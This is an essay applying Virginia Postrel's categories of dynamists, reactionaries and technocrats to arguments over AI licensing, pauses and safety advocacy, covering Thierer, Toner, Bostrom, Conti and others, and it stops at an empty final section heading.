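# Virginia Postrel's Stasist Categories and the Debate over AI Safety and Regulation

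## Postrel's categories: dynamists, reactionaries and technocrats

The American journalist Virginia Postrel sorts opinions about the future into dynamism and stasis. A dynamist expects progress to come from decentralized trial and error, competition and criticism, with no fixed end state in view. A stasist prefers stability or control to open-ended change. Postrel, who became editor-in-chief of the libertarian magazine Reason in 1989, published a first version of the distinction in 1990 and the full scheme in her 1998 book, *The Future and Its Enemies*. Her examples come from trade, medicine, city planning, hairdressing and the early internet. The policy analyst Adam Thierer and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner have since drawn on the book in arguments over proposals to license, limit or pause AI.

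### Two camps in 1990, three types in 1998

Postrel came to the idea through environmentalism. She told C-SPAN that around the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day she went back to green theorists who asked how societies ought to live, rather than what to do about air pollution, and was struck by the idea of stasis in their writing. In *The Ideology Shuffle*, a Washington Post article published that April, Postrel (1990) described a new split between "the proponents of economic dynamism and the advocates of stasis". In her account, the first group welcomed growth, immigrant shopkeepers and Silicon Valley, and accepted that creativity brings some disorder. The second warned of limits to growth, distrusted new technologies and mourned the loss of community. The split ran across left and right. For example, the staff of Chronicles, a magazine of the traditionalist right, had held a picnic for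 Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against new technology whom most people placed on the left.

The article had no category for technocrats, planners who wanted growth but also wanted to steer it. Postrel treated some regulation as stasist, including a California ballot initiative to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent by 2010, but she presented it as the program of a movement hostile to growth.

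She has since pointed out how much this change matters. In *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (Kabaservice, 2025), she said that the "abundance" movement, whose best-known members are center-left writers who want America to build more housing and energy, would have counted as dynamist under the 1990 scheme. Under the 1998 scheme, she puts two leading figures, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, closer to the technocrats. She did not insist that the later version was the right one. Anyone who wants a technology to advance under supervision is likewise a plausible dynamist under the first scheme and a likely stasist under the second.

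In *The Future and Its Enemies*, Postrel kept dynamism as a single category and defined it more strictly as "not just change but evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation". She divided stasists into two groups according to what they value most. Reactionaries value stability, and technocrats value control.

A reactionary wants to restore a real or imagined past and then keep it from changing. Postrel's leading example is E. F. Schumacher, the economist whose *Small Is Beautiful* was a bestseller in the 1970s. Schumacher wrote that "the central concept of wisdom is permanence", and praised peasant societies, Burma in particular, for putting less strain on people than rich countries do. He complained that modern transport and communications had made people "footloose", and compared a country of mobile people to a ship whose cargo is not tied down. In Postrel's account, this is a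 complete social ideal rather than a dislike of one particular machine. People would stay where they are, and ambition and invention would not disturb tradition.

Unlike reactionaries, technocrats favor progress, Postrel writes, but they want somebody in charge of it and want it to follow a plan. Her main example is the health care plan that President Clinton proposed in the 1990s and failed to pass. It would have created a National Health Board and regional purchasing monopolies, controlled prices, and set details as fine as the ratio of specialists to primary care doctors. Postrel objected that the planners assumed health care institutions would not and should not change much over time, and so left little room for experiment. Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that this kind of stasis is compatible with growth as long as the growth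 is known and predictable in advance.

The three types differ most clearly in the rules they want. In a passage from Postrel's book that Cafe Hayek (2021) reproduces, reactionaries want rules that ban change, technocrats want rules that control outcomes, and dynamists want rules that let people form new ties and find better ways of doing things. Attitudes to technology therefore don't identify technocrats, many of whom are enthusiastic about it. One of Postrel's examples is Newt Gingrich, who in 1984 marveled at the personal computer and the space program and wanted the country to shape them into a "coherent picture".

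### How the types mix, and who decides between them

Postrel warned that the line between reactionaries and technocrats is blurry, and her longest case study is about people crossing it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration imposed a moratorium on most sales of silicone-gel breast implants. Its commissioner, David Kessler, defended the decision on technocratic grounds, writing that the law "requires a positive demonstration of safety" and that nobody had to prove the devices unsafe first. Postrel argued that the science was a cover. She called the evidence of serious health problems "nonexistent" and thought the campaign against implants was driven by a dislike of artificial bodies. In her view, technocrats had built a regulatory system to manage change, and reactionaries had learned to use it to stop change altogether.

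That reading depends heavily on her view of the evidence. If the implants had been as dangerous as their critics believed, the agency would have been doing its job, and the hidden motive would matter much less. The case shows that a moratorium can serve reactionary ends, but it gives no way to tell from the moratorium alone whether it does.

The types are also ideals, and most people hold a mixture of views. Postrel told Powell in *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies*, a 2022 interview, that the scheme is a map and should not be confused with the landscape. Someone may want to free up house building and also want the FDA to regulate drugs tightly. Technocracy strikes most people as common sense: prohibit what is dangerous and subsidize what is good. Because modern democracies are normally governed this way, reactionaries and dynamists both need technocrats as allies,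 and so, in her words, "the technocrats decide who wins".

Postrel uses the internet as her example of technocrats siding with dynamists. She told Kabaservice that many center-left technocrats did so on internet questions in the late 1990s, and that few efforts to restrict the internet's development succeeded as a result. The same people might have supported restrictions instead, so even when someone is correctly labeled a technocrat, we can't predict from the label what they will support in a given dispute.

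Postrel means "technocrat" as a criticism, but not everyone who receives the label resents it. She says that Klein read her book and told her that he is a technocrat. She had criticized *Abundance*, the book he wrote with Thompson, for relying too much on central direction and too little on prices and experiment, but described him and Thompson as allies for the time being. In an interview with Lindsey (2024), *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, she called Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who ran much of the Vietnam War, "the ultimate technocrat", and counted the planners who bulldozed city neighborhoods for urban renewal in the same tradition. She also stood by the word "enemies" in her book's title.

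### Why dynamists trust trial and error

The criticism rests first on an argument about knowledge that Postrel takes largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The facts relevant to most decisions are scattered among millions of people. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot easily put it into words, and much of it concerns their own tastes and circumstances. No central authority can collect all this, so even a well-meaning official who tries to weigh costs against benefits lacks the necessary figures. People who are free to act on what they know put that knowledge to use without anyone having to gather it.

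*The Bonds of Life*, Postrel's adaptation for Reason of the book's chapter on rules, gives the example of the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon. When he moved from Britain to New York in 1966, state regulators required him to pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, techniques that his precision cuts had made obsolete. He refused, and eventually forced the regulators to promise a new test. Postrel does not think more sensible officials would have solved the problem, because the officials believed they were being sensible but didn't know what Sassoon and his customers knew.

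A second example is Habitat, an online world for owners of the Commodore 64 home computer. Its programmers could change any of its rules instantly, so limited power does not explain their failure to foresee what players would do. A treasure hunt that took weeks to build lasted less than a day because one player found the crucial clue almost at once. Other players noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while another bought them for 100, and by doing the same with more expensive goods they multiplied the money supply fivefold overnight. The designers learned to let users create their own games. The doll trade supports the dynamist case less well, though, since it also shows people exploiting a gap in simple rules faster than anyone could close it.

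Postrel's argument about knowledge explains why planners fail, but she turns to Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about the history of everyday objects, to explain why anyone should expect improvement without a plan. Petroski's phrase "form follows failure" means that as soon as people have something, whether a tool, a recipe or an institution, they see what is wrong with it and want to correct it, so the demand for progress never runs out. She told Kabaservice that she took the matching idea about supply from the economist Paul Romer: people can recombine existing resources and ideas in so many ways that the possibilities are practically endless.

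Mises Review objected that asking whether a person favors change as such tells us nothing, because some changes are good and others bad. Postrel replied, in the interview with Powell, that she had never equated dynamism with change or called all change good. Experiments often fail, and criticism and competition exist to expose the failures. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much her argument depends on people surviving their errors and being able to correct them, since learning by trial and error works only under those conditions. Postrel herself asks in the book's introduction whether we consider mistakes "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation". She treats the answer as a mark of temperament that separates stasists from dynamists. But whether mistakes can be corrected could also be a question of fact, with different answers for hairdressing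 and nuclear weapons.

### The five dynamist rules

Postrel objects to detailed rules that prescribe results, not to all rules or to the state itself; she told Kabaservice that she is not an anarchist. Reason sets out five features of the rules she favors.

1. They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge. A rule should be a foundation on which people can build, where the New York hairdressing test was closer to a blueprint.
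2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. The internet's basic protocols move packets of data without regard to what is inside them, much as a shipping container can hold chainsaws or dolls, and this left room for uses that the designers never imagined.
3. They permit commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable. The economist Hernando de Soto described two people in Lima who could run a good button factory together but had no way to enforce a deal, so that each would go into business with a relative instead.
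4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. People may challenge an established idea in words or by offering an alternative, and nobody may run an experiment while sheltered from the consequences of its failure.
5. They provide a framework within which people can create more specific rules that compete with one another. A university can have a strict code of conduct, and McDonald's can insist on identical menus, as long as students and customers are free to go elsewhere.

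The third and fourth features need a working legal system. Postrel wants courts to enforce contracts and governments to stop people from silencing critics by force. She credits the British authorities with protecting the novelist Salman Rushdie and with enforcing the law against violence by the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. The fifth feature allows rules, however rigid, but only at levels below the top, where people can leave. Firms can't opt out of a national law that binds all of them, so it has to be simpler and more general than a company policy.

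### Postrel on AI

Postrel's recent comments on AI are about work. In the 2024 interview with Lindsey, she expected AI to make many white-collar jobs obsolete, such as those of young graduates who write press releases. In an August 2026 conversation with Lindsey (2026), *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, she expected the effects to be slow and complicated, with winners and losers at more than one income level and some movement from office work toward jobs that require a person's physical presence. She thought that most people who worry about AI worry about paying the mortgage, and that mainly intellectuals fear a life without purpose.

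She compared these workers with the original Luddites. The Luddites she has in mind were hand weavers who prospered when mechanical spinning gave them plenty of thread, then lost their work to power looms. In 2022 she had told Powell that they "were not stasists", because they weren't attached to a medieval ideal but feared that their children would starve. She still thought the government had been right to let the looms go ahead, and added that a richer society can use redistribution to ease such a transition. By the same reasoning, a worker who fears losing a paycheck to AI is not a stasist either, whatever one thinks of the policies the worker supports.

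Postrel did not mention AI safety advocates, the licensing of AI models or a pause in AI development in either the August 2026 conversation or the 2025 interview with Kabaservice.

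## The case for calling AI regulators and pause advocates stasists

Thierer applied Postrel's ideas to AI in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, he asked what the law should presume about a new AI product before anyone knows its effects. The precautionary principle lets officials restrict a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm, while permissionless innovation lets people experiment by default and has the law respond once harm appears. Thierer stated the precautionary principle in a strict form, in which creators must prove that their technology will not cause "any theoretical harms". The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which he quoted as the classic version, is weaker. It calls for protective measures where an activity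 threatens harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

Thierer cited Postrel in describing the attitude that permissionless innovation requires. She had asked whether people see mistakes as permanent or correctable, and he wrote that progress requires people to see them as correctable. He did not call anyone a stasist in the essay.

Adam Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the stasist label in *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, a September 2023 interview in the technology newsletter Digital Future Daily. He named *The Future and Its Enemies* as the book that had most shaped his idea of the future, and said that the conflict it describes was "now playing out in the AI wars". A day earlier, he had debated AI regulation at the Brookings Institution with people who, he said, wanted to freeze progress or regulate it very aggressively because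 of a hypothetical worst case.

Thierer also listed the proposals that alarmed him: sweeping licensing regimes, massive restrictions on chips and data centers, a new regulatory agency and possibly an international one as well, and, at the extreme, widespread surveillance of the technology. He couldn't remember anyone proposing such things nine months earlier.

In the interview he described stasists as people who defend the status quo, or "a particular potential future", and will use the law to do it. He didn't mention technocrats, though most of the proposals on his list are technocratic. A licensing agency decides who may go forward and on what terms, rather than restoring an earlier order, and that is the kind of control over change that Postrel had in mind.

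Postrel's scheme also helps to explain the alliances that have formed since. By the summer of 2026, the right-wing populist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had both endorsed plans for partial nationalization of AI companies, as Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton, noted in Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*. Their alliance recalls the picnic that traditionalists held for Jeremy Rifkin. But two people can want the same restriction for different reasons, so the alliance alone doesn't show that either dislikes open-ended change.

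### From ignorance to permission

Behind the label is an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody knows enough to foresee what harms AI will cause.
2. Trial and error finds those harms and teaches people how to correct them.
3. A requirement to get approval in advance prevents the trials, and so prevents the learning.
4. The law should therefore permit AI by default and deal with harms as they appear.

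Failed predictions of catastrophe give some support to the claim about foresight. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the twentieth century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but they count less against someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, because a risk of that size usually passes without disaster. The record also can't include a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

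*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, a 2026 International Center for Law & Economics essay by the lawyer Jeffrey Depp, rests the claim on theory instead. Washington was arguing over whether Congress, federal agencies or the states should regulate AI. Depp argued that none of them can do it well, because regulators lack the knowledge to determine what AI should become and politics would gradually turn limited oversight into expansive control. The first reason is the argument about scattered knowledge that Postrel took from Hayek. A summary from the Committee for Justice, where Depp works, credits Hayek and his fellow Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises but uses none of Postrel's terms. According to the summary, uncertainty is a permanent feature of innovation that better data cannot remove, and the right response is humility, though not a regulatory vacuum.

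The strength of this argument depends on how much a given rule requires officials to know. An agency would need knowledge that nobody has to choose the best uses of AI, but far less to bar the release of a model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Ignorance is also a problem for the optimists, because if we can't foresee AI's harms, we can't foresee that they will be small or easy to repair.

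Thierer bases the claim about trial and error on the work of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* inspired Thierer's own book on permissionless innovation. In comments on an online forum, Thierer quoted Wildavsky's attack on "trial without error", the demand to know how something will turn out before anyone tries it. A society that accepts this demand can do nothing new, and it keeps its old dangers because people never get to test safer alternatives. Wildavsky's point is strong, and anyone who wants to delay AI has to consider the patients whom a delayed medical tool would have saved.

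Thierer adds in his 2022 essay that rules written in advance miss harms that people discover only through use. He quotes Wilbur Wright, who said that people who want perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. But the Wright brothers mostly risked their own lives, and after a crash somebody could build a better airplane. The lesson applies to AI failures that are similarly limited, such as a chatbot's wrong answer or a biased hiring program, but not to an error that nobody survives or can reverse.

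Thierer argues that prior approval interrupts learning by raising the cost of each attempt. Firms improve their products and lower their prices by making things and seeing what goes wrong, and he cites the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power and advanced aviation. Rules are also slow to improve. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated, although the figure doesn't separate obsolete rules from those that still work. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and suppresses experimentation.

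All this shows that prior approval can slow learning, but not that it stops learning. Thierer himself quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who says people evaluate a technology by testing it in laboratories, building prototypes, running pilot programs and watching what happens in use. A rule that applies only at release still allows laboratory tests and prototypes, and may even lead to more testing than a company would have done by itself. A rule that applies before training begins prevents much more, so the objection is stronger the earlier officials step in.

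Permission by default still leaves a role for the law. Thierer wants injured people to sue, agencies to recall defective products, and consumer protection law to apply to AI as it does to other goods. He took the same position in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on "giant" AI systems. In the Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), he called the reaction to AI a "technopanic" and quoted an essay he had written with the think-tank scholars Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole. The three argued that civil rights law and sector regulators already covered AI, and that governments could develop new tools for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems".

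Remedies after the fact work well when the injured person can identify who did the damage and the defendant can pay for it. They suit faulty products better than disasters whose damages would exceed any company's assets.

### The exception for catastrophe

Thierer makes exceptions to the permissive default. In 2022 he wrote that the most extreme precautionary controls should be reserved for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought some police uses of algorithmic profiling might already meet this test. He wrote that autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", did meet it, and that the precautionary principle was "the right default" for them. He also accepted limits on nuclear and chemical technologies, including some civilian uses.

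Because that list uses the word "or", read literally it covers any catastrophic harm, however unlikely, including the extinction that AI safety advocates fear. Thierer seems to have meant something stricter, since he justified precaution about killer robots by saying that the catastrophic result of unrestricted use was "abundantly clear". In the 2023 interview he was stricter still, and complained that his opponents at Brookings were "unable to show conclusively how their fears might happen".

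This standard fits badly with the claim that nobody can foresee AI's harms. If the claim is true, nobody could conclusively prove a new kind of danger until the damage had occurred, so the exception would cover only dangers we already understand, such as weapons. Thierer's complaint is fair against an advocate who offers only a frightening story, but laboratory experiments and accidents that stop short of disaster can provide stronger evidence than a story without being conclusive proof. The 2022 essay has a more usable standard. It requires critics to support their fears with a risk analysis that also counts what society loses by waiting. An AI safety advocate could accept that standard and still disagree with Thierer about the result.

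Thierer has another objection to pauses that doesn't depend on trial and error. The key points on the R Street Institute's page for his paper *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) describe calls for bans or pauses as largely futile, because no major power will hold back while its adversaries may be advancing. In the paper, Thierer called for continuous communication and cooperation among countries and developers to head off risks as they arise. If his objection is right, it counts against a pause even for somebody who thinks the danger is real. It gives no reason to call the person who proposes a pause a stasist, since a plan can fail for lack of foreign cooperation whatever its author thinks of change.

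The editors of Bloomberg Opinion, whom Thierer quoted with approval on the 2023 letter, came closer to Postrel. They saw little harm in a brief, partial moratorium that drew attention to safety, but feared it would "evolve into a more generalized opposition to progress". Postrel had made a similar complaint about the breast implant moratorium. The editors were predicting what a pause would become, and people who sincerely want a short one can be wrong about that.

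### The label in looser hands

Other writers apply the idea with less care for Postrel's definitions. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* combines Thierer's permissionless innovation with the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey's "bourgeois bargain", under which a society leaves capitalists alone and they make it rich. The article argues that regulating AI in advance strengthens "stasist mindsets" by showing that the government shares stasist fears, and that scientists and inventors then give up on projects they expect officials to shut down. If this happened, it would be a serious cultural harm in addition to the cost of compliance, but the article gives no example of a researcher who changed course.

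The article defines stasists as people who "seek to freeze the world as it currently is". This definition weakens the article's case because it leaves out technocrats. A senator who wants AI companies to build better models under license isn't trying to freeze anything, and would count as a stasist only under Postrel's fuller scheme. The author also leaves it to others to decide which regulations may be necessary, so the article warns about the drawbacks of regulation more than it judges everyone who supports it.

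The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided friends from enemies more sharply, though without Postrel's vocabulary. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and listed "existential risk" among its names, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Andreessen called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. His closing list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" includes both Postrel and Hayek.

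Much of the manifesto is close to Postrel's book. Andreessen trusts local knowledge, treats markets as a way of discovering things, and expects central planning to fail. But he also praises President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, and regrets that the country didn't build them. Postrel would expect a technocrat to set a government target like this, with a number and a date. Andreessen judges a policy by whether it produces more technology, while Postrel asks whether it leaves people free to try different things, so they can reach different conclusions about the same policy.

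Postrel reposted Andreessen's manifesto on her newsletter and later commented on it with some reserve. She called manifestos "an inherently unintellectual genre" that inspires partly by leaving out details and difficulties. She had considered objecting to another name on the list, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who glorified war and wanted to destroy museums, because she saw in him a modernist rage to destroy the past instead of building on it. Her comment did not address AI policy or Andreessen's attack on "existential risk".

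### Who fits the reactionary type

Most of the people Thierer had in mind are technocrats, if they are stasists at all. Conti's essay is much closer to the position Postrel calls reactionary. He wants to limit the spread of "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning systems that imitate human personality and compete with human writers and artists, and to end the pursuit of superintelligence.

Conti mentions extinction, but his case doesn't depend on it. He thinks AI would do moral and cultural harm even if it were guaranteed to be safe, and that it has already done some. In his view, machines that use language have taken away what made human beings distinctive. Professors can no longer assign essays and trust that students wrote them, so students lose the practice through which people learn to think. Readers can't be sure that a person wrote what they are reading. Conti thinks individuals can't simply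 opt out, and compares AI with the smartphone, which no law requires but which a working adult can hardly do without. Someone who feared only catastrophe could welcome a safe world in which superintelligent machines produce everything and governments distribute the income, but Conti rejects even this best outcome as beneath the dignity of a species meant to achieve things.

Postrel would recognize Conti's attachment to continuity as reactionary. He writes that conservatives lament sudden change, and quotes Edmund Burke's fear that "no one generation could link with the other". Still, he doesn't fit the type exactly. He says he objects to one special technology, and he criticizes the left for embracing "degrowth". Unlike Schumacher, who praised permanence itself, Conti accepts gradual change, comparing society to a house that can gain a new wing but can't survive being burned down and replaced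 overnight. He even shares a concern with the dynamists, calling AI "a flattener and a homogenizer" that will leave people with fewer ways to excel.

Conti distrusts regulators as much as Depp does but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that governments regulate badly, so it is "technocratic hubris" to let AI advance and expect officials to control it later, and conservatives should choose "rejection, not regulatory fiddling". Doubt about what officials know therefore leads to permission only if one also believes, as Conti doesn't, that markets, courts and ordinary habit will correct the damage.

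James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favor of growth and technology, replied to Conti in August 2026 in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, writing that he "couldn't disagree more" with the idea that conservatives should oppose advances in AI (Pethokoukis 2026). In his summary of the piece, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45*, he answers Conti largely with evidence about how people adapt. He argues that people still prize art made by humans, that the trouble in schools is solvable and AI tutoring is underrated, and that human effort has kept its value through 250 years of technological progress. This is a good answer to the prediction that people will have nothing worthwhile to do, but a weaker answer to Conti's complaint about trust in the written word, because people can adapt to a loss and still be worse off.

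Pethokoukis calls Conti's position "change-abhorrent conservatism" and contrasts it with his own "Up Wing" conservatism, which welcomes the future. The first phrase describes a reactionary without using the word, but "Up Wing" is broader than "dynamist" because it could also include a technocrat who loved technology. His model Up Wing conservative is Ronald Reagan, whom he praises for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a government program to build defenses against nuclear missiles.

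Other conservative critics of AI are harder to classify than Conti. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names Senator Josh Hawley and the governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox among the prominent skeptics. It also quotes Brad Littlejohn, an adviser to a socially conservative AI policy group, who likened unconstrained AI development to a runaway train and said it was already harming children, workers and communities. Worry about communities may express a wish to keep an older way of life, but worry about workers is not necessarily stasist, since Postrel did not put even the Luddites in that category.

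## Helen Toner's narrower claim and the reply that safety advocates favour technology

Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. She says the board acted because Altman was not consistently candid, and denies that the dismissal was a plot by safety zealots, as some people believed. Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, agreed that AI safety ideas deserve criticism but thought the critics usually made the wrong complaint. They call AI safety advocates anti-technology, or "safetyists" who would remove every risk whatever the sacrifice. She found a better complaint in Postrel's book, which Thierer had recommended to her.

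Toner claims that some of the policies AI safety advocates have championed "are quite stasist", and that the community as a whole can have a stasist "vibe", but she doesn't think AI safety is inherently stasist. Her charge is narrower than Thierer's, because people can give up a policy or a habit without changing their minds about the dangers of AI.

### Four examples of stasis

Toner gives four examples in addition to a 2023 push to license the most powerful models. She never uses Postrel's word "technocrat", but all four fit that type far better than the reactionary one.

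The most extreme is "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which she calls probably her least favorite on existential risk. Bostrom pictures inventions as balls in an urn and asks what happens if humanity draws a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilization. As Brewer (2022) summarizes the argument in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued progress without safeguards would eventually put the means of catastrophe within reach of people willing to use them. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to cope with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone had invented the dangerous technology.

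A reactionary would want invention to stop. Bostrom's watchers would let it continue and intervene when someone was about to develop a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. That makes the watchers technocrats with unusually large powers. They would also face the problem that Postrel took from Hayek, since they would have to recognize a danger nobody had seen before.

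Toner allows that Bostrom may have been exploring a possibility more than recommending a policy. When people ask what she would do about black balls, she answers that if they exist we are probably doomed anyway. This concedes a good deal, because it offers no dynamist way to survive a true black ball. She adds that many dangerous technologies are more likely gray, with risks that depend on the society around them, and that AI safety thinking often ignores how much harm a remedy for black balls would do in a world without any. Anyone who weighs harms and benefits should take that last objection seriously. Brewer had made a similar case on the Effective Altruism Forum three years earlier, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that worldwide surveillance was not a good idea as things stood.

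Many AI safety advocates also long assumed that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Toner cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper which concluded that reducing the number of competing teams helps. If developers came close to human-level AI before anyone knew how to make it pursue the goals its makers intended, they could coordinate more easily if there were only a few of them. A government could also oversee a few companies more easily than many. Technocrats favour small numbers of organisations for the same reason, as with the regional purchasing monopolies in Clinton's health care plan. But having fewer developers reduces competition, through which one developer can expose another's mistakes, including mistakes about safety.

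Nonproliferation, an idea familiar from nuclear weapons, means preventing misuse by limiting who has dangerous AI. Somebody then has to decide which abilities are dangerous and who may have them, which is a technocrat's job. The broader the policy, the more stasist it is. Keeping the design of a deadly virus secret requires little knowledge of what the public would do with it, but withholding a general-purpose model means guessing at uses that millions of people have not yet thought of.

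Toner also objects to the habit, in some AI safety circles, of asking people for their "theory of victory", the end state they are working toward. She thinks it is reasonable to plan backward from a goal but a mistake to fix on one outcome. Postrel's dynamism, by contrast, has no end state. Most of the theories Toner has heard involve a single project building human-level AI, whether international, American or run by the "good" laboratory. People who propose these theories have a technocrat's answer to who should be in charge, but they usually put off planning what that person should do next.

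These examples are a thought experiment, an assumption, a strategy and a conversational habit. Toner's evidence that they reflect a wider attitude is mostly her own experience. She is well placed to judge, but she doesn't try to measure how many AI safety advocates share it. She also reports that the attitude is changing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has helped get the community to treat concentrated power as a danger. Jeremy Howard, an outsider who expects AI to become very powerful, thinks centralized control is a worse risk than a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

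### Enthusiasts who want an exception

The AI safety advocates Toner knows are nerdy early adopters who admire the industrial revolution. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they like to think in expected value, which means weighting each possible result by its probability. People who reason this way are not trying to remove every risk, because a bet with a small chance of a huge benefit can be well worth making.

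Toner is describing her own circle, but several writers fit her description. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, imagined in *The Dial of Progress* (2023) that society had one dial for everything from housing and energy to AI. Turning it up lets people build without permission, and turning it down gives more people the power to stop them. Mowshowitz would turn it all the way up, even though he admits that doing so with AI on the same dial might get everyone killed, because he thinks a richer and more hopeful society would also make better decisions about AI. He would prefer separate dials, so that people could build freely in almost every field while being careful about extinction.

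Mowshowitz used the dial to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, both of whom he respected, had answered warnings about AI with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He theorised that they thought public debate couldn't handle a narrow exception, so they treated any talk of extinction as a push against progress in general. He proposed a trade in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for progress in housing, energy and medicine, while people like Cowen would stop dismissing the danger in public. Mowshowitz doesn't mention Postrel, but his dial measures something close to her dynamism: how often people need permission, rather than how much they like machines.

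Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks, began to doubt in the late 2010s whether he should work on science and technology at all. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) rejected the assumption that an optimist must deny the danger. He compared an optimist who denies it to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. He argued that a wise optimist takes the danger seriously and works to overcome it. He called his own position "coceleration", the acceleration of safety and capabilities together. His distinction between wise and foolish optimism does not draw on Postrel's categories, and a dynamist or a technocrat could be either kind of optimist.

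James Miller, an economist at Smith College, has had a harder time reconciling his views. In an October 2025 Faster, Please! podcast, he told Pethokoukis that he was a "free-market AI doomer". He had come to believe in markets as a young man, and he likened his later conclusion that they were driving the world toward a technology that would destroy it to losing one's religion. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, Miller added a personal reason to want the technology he fears. After a stroke left him in constant pain, he began using AI to compare treatments. He is inclined to put off a risky radiation treatment, partly because AI may soon make a much safer one possible and partly because taking the risk would be pointless if AI kills everyone first. He does not refer to Postrel in explaining his views.

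These writers are plainly not reactionaries. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini doesn't seem to be one either. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini 2025), he is very excited by language models and worried about society for that reason. But Postrel's technocrats want progress too, so enthusiasm for technology doesn't rebut the charge of being a technocrat, as her example of Newt Gingrich shows.

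People's hopes for technology don't show what they want the law to do, because enthusiasts can also support the most restrictive policies. The podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025) traces the movement against superintelligence to the Extropians, extreme techno-optimists of the 1980s, and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two of its guests, Connor Leahy and Nate Soares, argue for a global halt to the AI race.

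Appealing to expected value is an even weaker defense. A venture capitalist who bets on a long shot risks the fund's money and learns within a few years whether the bet paid off. But an official who calculates a technology's expected value for everybody faces Hayek's problem that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. Being willing to make such calculations may therefore be a sign of a technocrat.

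The better defense is that the exception is narrow. Somebody who wants fewer permit requirements for houses, reactors and medicines, and wants controls on only the most powerful AI systems, is a dynamist about most things and a technocrat about one. Postrel accepts that people mix the types this way. Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is a free-market example. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but joined Ben Buchanan, his counterpart from the Biden administration, in calling for guardrails against catastrophic risk.

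*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that an exception for AI can be narrow. It cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labor raises economic growth at least tenfold. If the models are right, AI will eventually produce most new inventions and most improvements in living standards, and a pause today would be like a pause on electricity in 1880. This is a serious objection to a general halt, as Miller's own hopes for medicine illustrate, but a weaker one to controls on a few systems that leave people free to build and use the rest. The comparison with electricity also slightly supports concern about AI's risks, because a technology that drives nearly all growth could do damage on the same scale.

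Some people would restrain AI without a planner. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* starts from the premise that nobody may risk your life without your agreement. A company that wants to fly planes over your house can pay you enough that you gladly accept, if the danger is small. The essay argues that AI developers should pay in the same way, except that they put everyone at risk and the risk is large. This replaces an expert's judgment with a price, which should appeal to a dynamist. But somebody would still have to estimate the risk, and if the estimate were high, no company could afford to pay, so the result could be close to a ban.

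### Mistakes that nobody can correct

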